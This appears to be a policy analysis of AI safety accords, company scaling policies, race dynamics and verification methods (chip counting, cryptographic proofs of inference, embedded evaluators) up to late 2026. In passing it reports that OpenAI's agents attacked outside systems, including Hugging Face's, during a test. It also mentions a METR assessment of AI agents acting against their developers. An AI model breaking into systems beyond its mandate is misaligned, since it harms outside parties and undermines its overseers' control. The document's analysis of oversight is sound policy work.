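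At the summits, reports and institutions look more like a substitute for behavioral constraints. The scientific report is not allowed to recommend policies, and no one else is assigned to draft limits. The Seoul texts went further than Bletchley's, but the Paris and New Delhi declarations were less demanding, and neither revisited the missing thresholds.

Better evidence for a first stage comes from outside the summit declarations. California and New York have turned the promise to publish a safety framework into law, though both rejected a ban on releasing dangerous models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) appeared in July, the same month as the first UN dialogue on AI governance. At the dialogue, according to IISD, Secretary-General António Guterres named "red lines" as one of four priorities. His speech did not create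 a mandate, however, and the panel's co-chairs have declined to recommend policies.

The AI summits now have hosts through 2028, according to the update Velasco and colleagues published in July 2026. The next is in Geneva in 2027. If governments there assign a named body to propose a limit by a fixed date, the case for a first stage will be much stronger, even if they do not yet agree to be bound by the result.

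## Race pressure and changes of government

If a company holds back a dangerous model and a rival releases a similar one a month later, the company can lose customers to the rival without making the public any safer. How much a company loses by keeping a promise can therefore depend on whether its rivals keep it too.

### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are invented and give the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

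| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If companies A and B both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only A races, it gets 2, and if only A holds back, it gets 0. A therefore does best by doing whatever it expects B to do.

Usually A can't be sure that B will hold back. If A puts the probability at p, holding back is worth 3p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better only when p is more than one half. Two companies that both want restraint can end up racing because neither trusts the other enough. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

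The problem is harder if racing alone is more rewarding, for instance because the first company to release a model captures most of the market. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2, A does better by racing whatever B does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for racing helps in that case, but more trust doesn't.

Companies can publish reports despite race pressure because the benefit hardly depends on what rivals do. If the goodwill a report earns is worth more than the report costs, the company gains whether or not anyone else publishes. The exception is a report that reveals something valuable to competitors, but a company that writes its own report can usually leave that out. Governments can also fund reports on their own, as Britain did when it paid for most of the scientific report without needing China to pay for one too.

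### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Some companies have named their rivals as a reason for loosening their promises, which is the most direct evidence that race pressure matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. Under a clause on "marginal risk", OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

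- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions rule out a quiet adjustment based on a rumour. But the first condition gets easier to meet as rivals behave worse, because a second dangerous model adds less risk than the first. The third condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to that developer's level. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival's rate 3, the third condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 4.

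Rivals can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not apply the three conditions to that step.

The exception was a precaution at the time. OpenAI wrote in the same document that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's post about the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the exception as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. But the exception also covers a system that a rival has only developed, which would be much harder to confirm.

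### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. In its original 2023 policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

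Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. The lists differ most for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work, test its models systematically, and publish the results with outside review.

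The new version also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. In effect, Anthropic gave up much of a behavioral constraint and added documents it must produce.

Anthropic's explanation resembles the game above. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. Anthropic therefore loosened its promise because it expected to fall behind if it paused, before any rival had forced the choice.

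Anthropic also writes that the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That is slightly too strong, because the previous policy already let it lower its standard if a less careful rival had similar capabilities. Version 3.0 made competition a much larger part of the policy, and an appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

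| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead in building a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All its close competitors can make that argument for their own models | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| One competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

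No entry covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the case where race pressure is strongest. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in that decision, the risk report must analyse the competition, and Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

A company in an assurance game would behave roughly this way, but Anthropic sets a higher standard of proof than A does in the example. A holds back if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold back too. Anthropic wants "strong evidence" about every close competitor, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

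Besides citing competition, Anthropic (2026) wrote in a post explaining the change that its danger levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are available. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, it cited the highest security standard in a RAND report, which RAND itself calls "currently not possible".

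These reasons are credible, but they also suited Anthropic. Pausing until it met an impossible standard would have meant stopping indefinitely, and the company rewrote the policy before it reached that point. It could have made the requirements easy enough to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Retreating openly was better than diluting the requirements, though it still left the public with a weaker promise.

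A more basic criticism is that Anthropic contributes to the race it cites. Its strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this strategy works best for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its safety practices are "woefully inadequate". On this view, Anthropic could set an example from second place and do less damage.

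Some evidence supports the race to the top. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. Amodei also says he asked recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. But the prospect of a good reputation with recruits is more likely to persuade a company to publish a framework or add a safeguard than to halt development and lose its lead.

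Later versions did not restore the promise. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, but the clarification did not require it to. Updates that spring also gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors.

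### A new administration in Washington

The effect of the race on governments is harder to isolate because American policy changed at the same time. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required, among other things, that companies training the largest models notify the government and share their safety test results. Three days later Trump signed an order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. The requirement was a legally binding behavioral constraint, but because it came from a president and not from Congress, the next president could end it without legislation.

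Vice President Vance defended the new approach in his speech to the Paris summit that February. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that established companies often ask for safety rules because these protect them from competitors. He also said the United States intended to remain the leader in AI and warned other governments against working with authoritarian ones. Only part of this was about China, and the administration would probably have opposed strict rules even without a foreign rival.

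The administration's position had changed little by September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither he nor Congress was rushing to act. Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026) reported that by late October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see the AI leaders as a political liability.

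### What had slipped before January 2025

If the new administration were the main cause, most promises should have held until it took office. Several had not.

| What slipped | When | President |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for the British institute to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | By April 2024 | Biden |
| A second round of American–Chinese talks on AI | After May 2024 | Biden |
| Work on proposals for shared risk thresholds | Autumn 2024 | Biden |
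| American support for the summit declaration in Paris | February 2025 | Trump |
| American backing for the scientific report | By the second edition, in February 2026 | Trump |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | February 2026 | Trump |
| British access to new American models before release | September 2026, for a few weeks | Trump |

The first and third rows are behavioral constraints, and both already had problems while a supportive administration was in office. Rivalry with China also does little to explain the early problems with access. Matt Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Britain, expected commercial pressure to shorten testing, and that pressure came mainly from other American companies.

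The new administration reduced American participation in the accords. A change in political priorities explains this better than rivalry with China, which was already intense under Biden. His administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and still signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China a year later. Withdrawing support from the scientific report also gave American companies no advantage over Chinese ones, because the report binds nobody.

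The timing is an imperfect test, though, because the rivalry intensified in the same weeks that the policy changed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, and the model's low cost and strong performance alarmed American investors and politicians. Another president might also have become less willing to restrain American companies.

Labour came to power in Britain in July 2024 promising stricter AI rules, yet the British AI institute still relies on companies' consent. A change of government can disrupt existing promises, but even a government that wants stricter rules may fail to deliver them.

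The two causes also reinforce each other. A company is more willing to hold back if it expects a law to bind its rivals soon. The new administration made such a law less likely, which probably made restraint look like a bigger competitive disadvantage to companies that might otherwise have accepted it. Anthropic cited the political climate when it loosened its policy.

### Calls for a joint slowdown

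On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted a way to slow down together, as people in an assurance game should.

Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test. He proposed three steps. In the first, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that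 coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk were among the supporters. These endorsements seem to count against the idea that companies will always resist limits, but they are weak evidence about whether companies would keep them. In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so both would sincerely endorse restraint, but each would then gain by cheating. Endorsing a limit that nobody has written yet also commits a company to little.

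The leading companies may also favor a slowdown out of self-interest. It could preserve their lead, so they may value it more than their challengers do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives were driving a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

### The antitrust problem

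A joint slowdown also carries legal risk. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". On 18 September, six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming, according to the Associated Press, that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

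In the first version of the game, joint restraint is worth 3 to each company and racing alone is worth 2. If joint restraint carries an expected legal cost of more than 1, each company does better by racing even when it trusts its rival completely. Even an unsuccessful suit could have some of this effect, since lawyers may advise companies to avoid the subject while it is pending. A law that limited every company's pace would largely solve the problem, because companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with competitors. Regulators could also explain which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question that November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed such guidance.

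The White House brought six companies together on 29 September but did not ask them to slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", and that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

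The provision for outside evaluators might still lead to some behavioral constraints, but the accord is too recent to judge. The accord came less than three weeks after the endorsements of a slower pace, but the companies and the president did not use it to limit the pace. Amodei called it only "a start".

### Acting alone

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would bind every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Using that power would require the kind of shared thresholds that ministers had promised at Seoul. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and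 Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day.

Support for an enforceable law is better evidence than support for a voluntary slowdown, because a company that planned to cheat would have reason to oppose inspectors and penalties. But it isn't conclusive, since companies can still lobby over its details, as technology groups did in California.

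Anthropic also acted without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as people intend). Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also describes a training delay, until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general releases, so Amodei may have announced both.

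This delay is a counterexample to the claim that no company will hold back alone. Together with the restricted release of Mythos that April, it makes Anthropic's conduct look better than its written policy. But the delay was short, and Anthropic chose its length. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors apparently did not expect the delay to do much damage. One day's share price is a crude measure, but it suggests that a leading company can show some restraint without much financial harm. A pause of a year, or one by a company struggling to catch up, would be a harder test.

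Amodei still opposes a general pause. He calls it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Countries therefore face the same game as companies, and an agreement among American companies would not resolve it. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him on this point, Amodei also argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as restricting its access to chips. If so, rivalry with China is a better argument against a long pause than against a delay of a few weeks or months.

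## The absence of verification

A company that would hold back if its rivals did the same needs a way to know what they are doing. None of the non-binding accords signed before November 2026 provided one. They created no inspector with a right of entry, no duty to report to someone who would check the report, and no penalty for breaking a promise.

| Accord | The closest it comes to a check | Why it falls short |
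|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Companies report publicly on their own models | Nobody monitors the other promises |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Companies answer a questionnaire that the OECD publishes | Companies may stay out, and those that answer describe themselves |
| Bletchley statement on testing (2023) | Governments see that outside tests happen | No company has to hand over a model |
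| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Governments publish what they think appropriate | Each government decides what that is |
| Seoul Commitments (2024) | Companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | A company may answer that nobody does |
| Paris and New Delhi declarations (2025, 2026) | Another summit follows | Nobody has to report there on earlier promises |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Companies work with outside auditors | Companies pick the auditors, and nothing happens if they don't |

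The last of these comes closest to creating an inspector. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. President Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

### When breaking a promise pays

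Suppose a signatory would gain g by breaking a promise, the chance that others find out is p, and the penalty if they do is F. A signatory that cares only about its own gains and losses keeps the promise when p × F is greater than g.

In the earlier example, holding back a profitable model cost a company $20 million and brought it benefits worth $6 million, so it gained $14 million by breaking its promise. Here is how that company would respond to different checks and penalties, in millions of dollars:

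| Chance of detection | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Does the company keep its promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | No |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | No |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | Yes |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | Yes |

Deterrence requires both a penalty and some chance of detection. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would not deter this company even if the attorney general were certain to catch it.

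Breaking a commitment usually carries some penalty, because a company that is caught may lose customers, recruits or the goodwill of regulators. That probably explains some of the compliance with the accords. But the penalty seems small, at least for some companies. xAI, for example, released a model that exceeded the company's own published limit and said that the limit did not apply.

Detection by itself doesn't help companies in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can help in an assurance game, because each company can see that the other has held back.

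### What inspectors could look for

Training a frontier model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. California's main duties begin at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run of this size would need about 29,000 of them working for 100 days. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as more than 30,000 American homes. With only 1,000 H100s hidden from inspectors, a company would need almost eight years to finish the run. Newer chips shorten these times, but a secret run of this size would still need many of them.

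This is why most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with chips. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require governments to accept continuous on-site checks of how chips at declared sites are used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys a wider range of methods, including some that rely on people, and rates how soon each could work. The readiness column below uses that paper's ratings where they exist and a rougher judgement for the rest.

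| Method | What it could detect | How ready it is | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Enough undeclared hardware for a large training run | Usable now at declared sites, harder for hidden ones | How much computing power a company or country has |
| Measuring power, heat and network traffic | Activity that doesn't fit what a site has declared | Gives clues now, but no proof | When a company trains, and on what scale |
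| Checking records of training runs | Forbidden training, or training larger than declared | Companies keep records, but proving them complete is hard | Training methods, among a company's most valuable secrets |
| Proving which model produced an answer | An unapproved model in use | Prototype | Almost nothing about the model |
| Interviewing staff | Secret projects and false records | Needs no new technology, only consent | Whatever the staff know |
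| Protecting whistleblowers and taking incident reports | Violations that insiders are willing to report | Within a year | Whatever the insider discloses |

Power meters can't show what a chip is computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the draft treaty would allow existing services such as ChatGPT to continue. It would therefore also restrict the numerical precision of chips' calculations, which would help to separate AI from other work. It would also assign a technical body to develop better tools, which implies that the present ones are not good enough.

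The proposed precedent for constant monitoring of AI is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It collects over a million pieces of encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The comparison supports the claim that governments will accept round-the-clock surveillance of sensitive sites. It is weaker evidence that such surveillance would work for AI, because nuclear inspectors track a material that is hard to make and can be weighed, while someone can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives. Counting chips also becomes less useful if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less computing power.

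Cryptography may be the best way to limit what inspectors learn. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that it describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A provider publishes a fingerprint of a model's weights and can then attach to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

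*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open model with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip produced proofs at about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, whereas the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. An ordinary processor can check a proof in about 17 seconds. But making a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model, so nobody is likely to prove every answer.

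A regulator could instead choose answers to check at random. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7–10% to a provider's computing bill. If the provider used an unapproved model for one answer in twenty, 100 random checks would have a better than 99% chance of catching it. But this works only for answers the regulator knows about. A proof about one answer can't rule out a secret model running elsewhere, and FlashProve does not cover training, so regulators would still have to account for the company's other chips.

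Most technical verification methods are weaker when models are kept secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that models used only inside a company are harder to monitor than those the public can use. Insiders could report some of what these methods miss. The same study rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible in less than a year, and says they would need protection such as guaranteed asylum and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. It gives the same rating to a central body that would take anonymous reports of worrying incidents.

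Those ratings seem optimistic for an agreement between rivals. A reporting channel is easy to set up, but a government would be promising to let its engineers report its secrets to foreigners and then leave the country. A whistleblower programme inside one democracy would be much easier to arrange.

### METR inside Anthropic

One company has already let outsiders look at the kind of evidence that an agreement on the pace of development would need. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. According to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential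 RSI in 2027* (2026), the data covered training methods, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Its main public evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which showed a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

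Readers could not see most of the evidence behind that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence showed.

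The access was still worth having, because an outsider with only the public report could not have known how close the judgment was. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

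METR has also criticised the company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk.

Redaction had mattered much less a few months earlier in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The difference in subject probably explains this. Evidence about how fast a company is improving its models, and why, is close to its most valuable trade secrets, and an agreement to slow development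 would need that evidence.

Redaction is less of a problem for inspectors than for the public. METR saw the evidence before Anthropic redacted it, and an official inspectorate could also read it in confidence and publish only a verdict. Other signatories would have to trust the inspectorate, as they trust the International Atomic Energy Agency. But METR was not such an inspectorate, because its access depended on Anthropic's permission.

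The companies also want a say in what evaluators publish. Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said something similar. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second measure would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare, and few organisations have the skills to evaluate them.

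Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should be expert and should hold no shares in the company they assess. The rule on shares removes one conflict of interest but leaves another, since an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason not to annoy the company.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. He found OpenAI's claim that they satisfied the White House accord plausible. If the claim is correct, a company can satisfy the accord while giving its auditors much less access than Anthropic gave METR.

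### Promises that needed no inspector

Of the twenty promises compared earlier, signatories kept nine only partly and let one lapse. Outsiders could detect seven of these ten failures without an inspector. If the lack of verification were the main reason that promises failed, most of the failures should have been ones that outsiders could not see.

| Promise | Who could tell without an inspector |
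|---|---|
| Report publicly on models | Anyone |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Anyone |
| Publish a safety framework | Anyone |
| Set risk thresholds and explain them | Anyone |
| Continue American–Chinese talks on AI | Both governments, and anyone who followed the news |
| Propose shared risk thresholds | Every government that had signed |
| Let governments test new models before release | The institute that did not get the model |
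| Test models by attacking them | Outsiders only in part |
| Share information on risks | Outsiders only in part |
| Not develop or deploy models that are too dangerous | Outsiders only in part |

Anyone could see without an inspection that Mistral and Zhipu had published no safety framework by the deadline. The ministers who wanted shared thresholds still needed someone to draft them, and until then inspectors would have had no thresholds to check against.

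The row on testing shows most clearly that detection was not the problem. The British institute knows better than anyone which models it received and when, so a new inspectorate would have given the government no new information.

So for these promises, the lack of penalties matters more than the lack of inspection. Verification matters more for the two promises to protect model weights and supervise military AI, where compliance was too hidden to grade. It would also matter for the promise not to develop a dangerous model, because a company could break it without releasing anything.

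### Why governments avoid deeper promises

The case for verification is stronger for promises that governments never made. A limit on how fast the United States and China may develop AI would be a deep promise. Either government could gain a great deal by cheating, and each would know that about the other. In the arithmetic above, g would be very large and, without inspections, p would be small.

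Arms control offers a close parallel, since the scope of the 1963 nuclear test ban followed what its members could check. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could mostly detect from a distance. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow.

Governments do sometimes make sweeping promises without inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors. The United States was promising little by signing, because it had already given up its own programme in 1969. The Soviet Union was promising much more, and it went on to build a huge secret programme.

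For AI, the evidence that concern about verification held governments back is indirect. No government is known to have proposed a limit on development and then dropped it because nobody could check compliance. President Trump publicly objects to global rules that would constrain AI, and better verification technology would not resolve that objection. Governments have also not used some verification methods that need little new technology, such as protected reporting channels for staff. If verification were the only obstacle, they would probably be working harder on it.

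### Whether vague promises are a response

A defender of the accords could reply that negotiators write vague terms because they know nobody can check a precise limit on secret research. On this view, the lack of verification weakens an accord before anyone signs it, so counting visible failures afterwards misses most of the effect.

A government that promised to limit training to a given amount of computing would be taking a serious risk if it could not count its rival's chips, and the phrase "as appropriate" gives it a way out. The draft treaty avoids such wording, but it had to include an intrusive inspection system to do so.

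The lack of verification is a much less convincing explanation for the vagueness of the promises that the accords actually contain. A clause giving the British institute each new model four weeks before release would have been precise, and the institute could have checked compliance by comparing dates. A deadline for sending ministers a draft of the thresholds would have been just as easy to check. In these cases, vague wording protected the signatories from checks that were already possible.

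Wang and colleagues also suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they have changed anything, a check that would need no inspectors. The researchers found that another set of White House commitments, agreed in 2024 to combat image-based sexual abuse, already followed some of their recommendations.

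## The Paris Declaration of November 2026

The promises in the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also called the Paris Call, include protected reporting channels for company staff, outside evaluation of models, and ways to shut models down. They place greater demands on companies than the summit declarations did. The declaration is too recent to assess, but most of its promises resemble earlier ones, whose results suggest what to expect by the end of 2027.

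### The meeting and the two lists

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft among the roughly 50 participants, many of whom joined by video. The signatories included OpenAI and Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into during a test that summer.

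Governments published different lists of signatories:

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | The same, without Sakana AI |
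| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Canadian list comes from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which adds that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain therefore probably joined or confirmed late, and press reports of six countries and ten companies relied on the earlier list. The Dutch list is the better guide because it is newer. It is harder to explain why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disappeared from the list just as Japan joined.

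The texts also differ slightly. In the Canadian version, the signatories want "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification" to the list. The Canadian statement went online about an hour before the French one, so it may reproduce an earlier draft. The word "verification" appears nowhere else in the declaration, although outside evaluators and whistleblowers could provide some verification.

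The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier. They may have preferred it because it had their own government's support and let them pick their auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both accords.

The declaration credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with helping lay the groundwork for cooperation. This is probably the appeal for stronger human oversight that leaders from more than twenty countries made on 21 September. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France had not signed it.

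### Eight promises

The full text from the Government of the Netherlands contains eight promises specific enough to code.

| Promise | Type | Who has to act | Hedge or gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Deliverable | Governments, researchers and developers together | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Deliverable | Everyone who evaluates models | Only "non-sensitive findings"; the repository "could encompass" test results |
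| Ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards | Constraint | Developers, under national authorities | Applies only where an authority has set or recognised a standard |
| Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Deliverable | Each developer | The developer decides how much detail to give |
| Support evaluation by independent evaluators | Constraint | Each developer | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate" |
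| Build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Constraint | Each developer | Only operations "within their control" |
| Report incidents and share warnings | Constraint | Governments and developers | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
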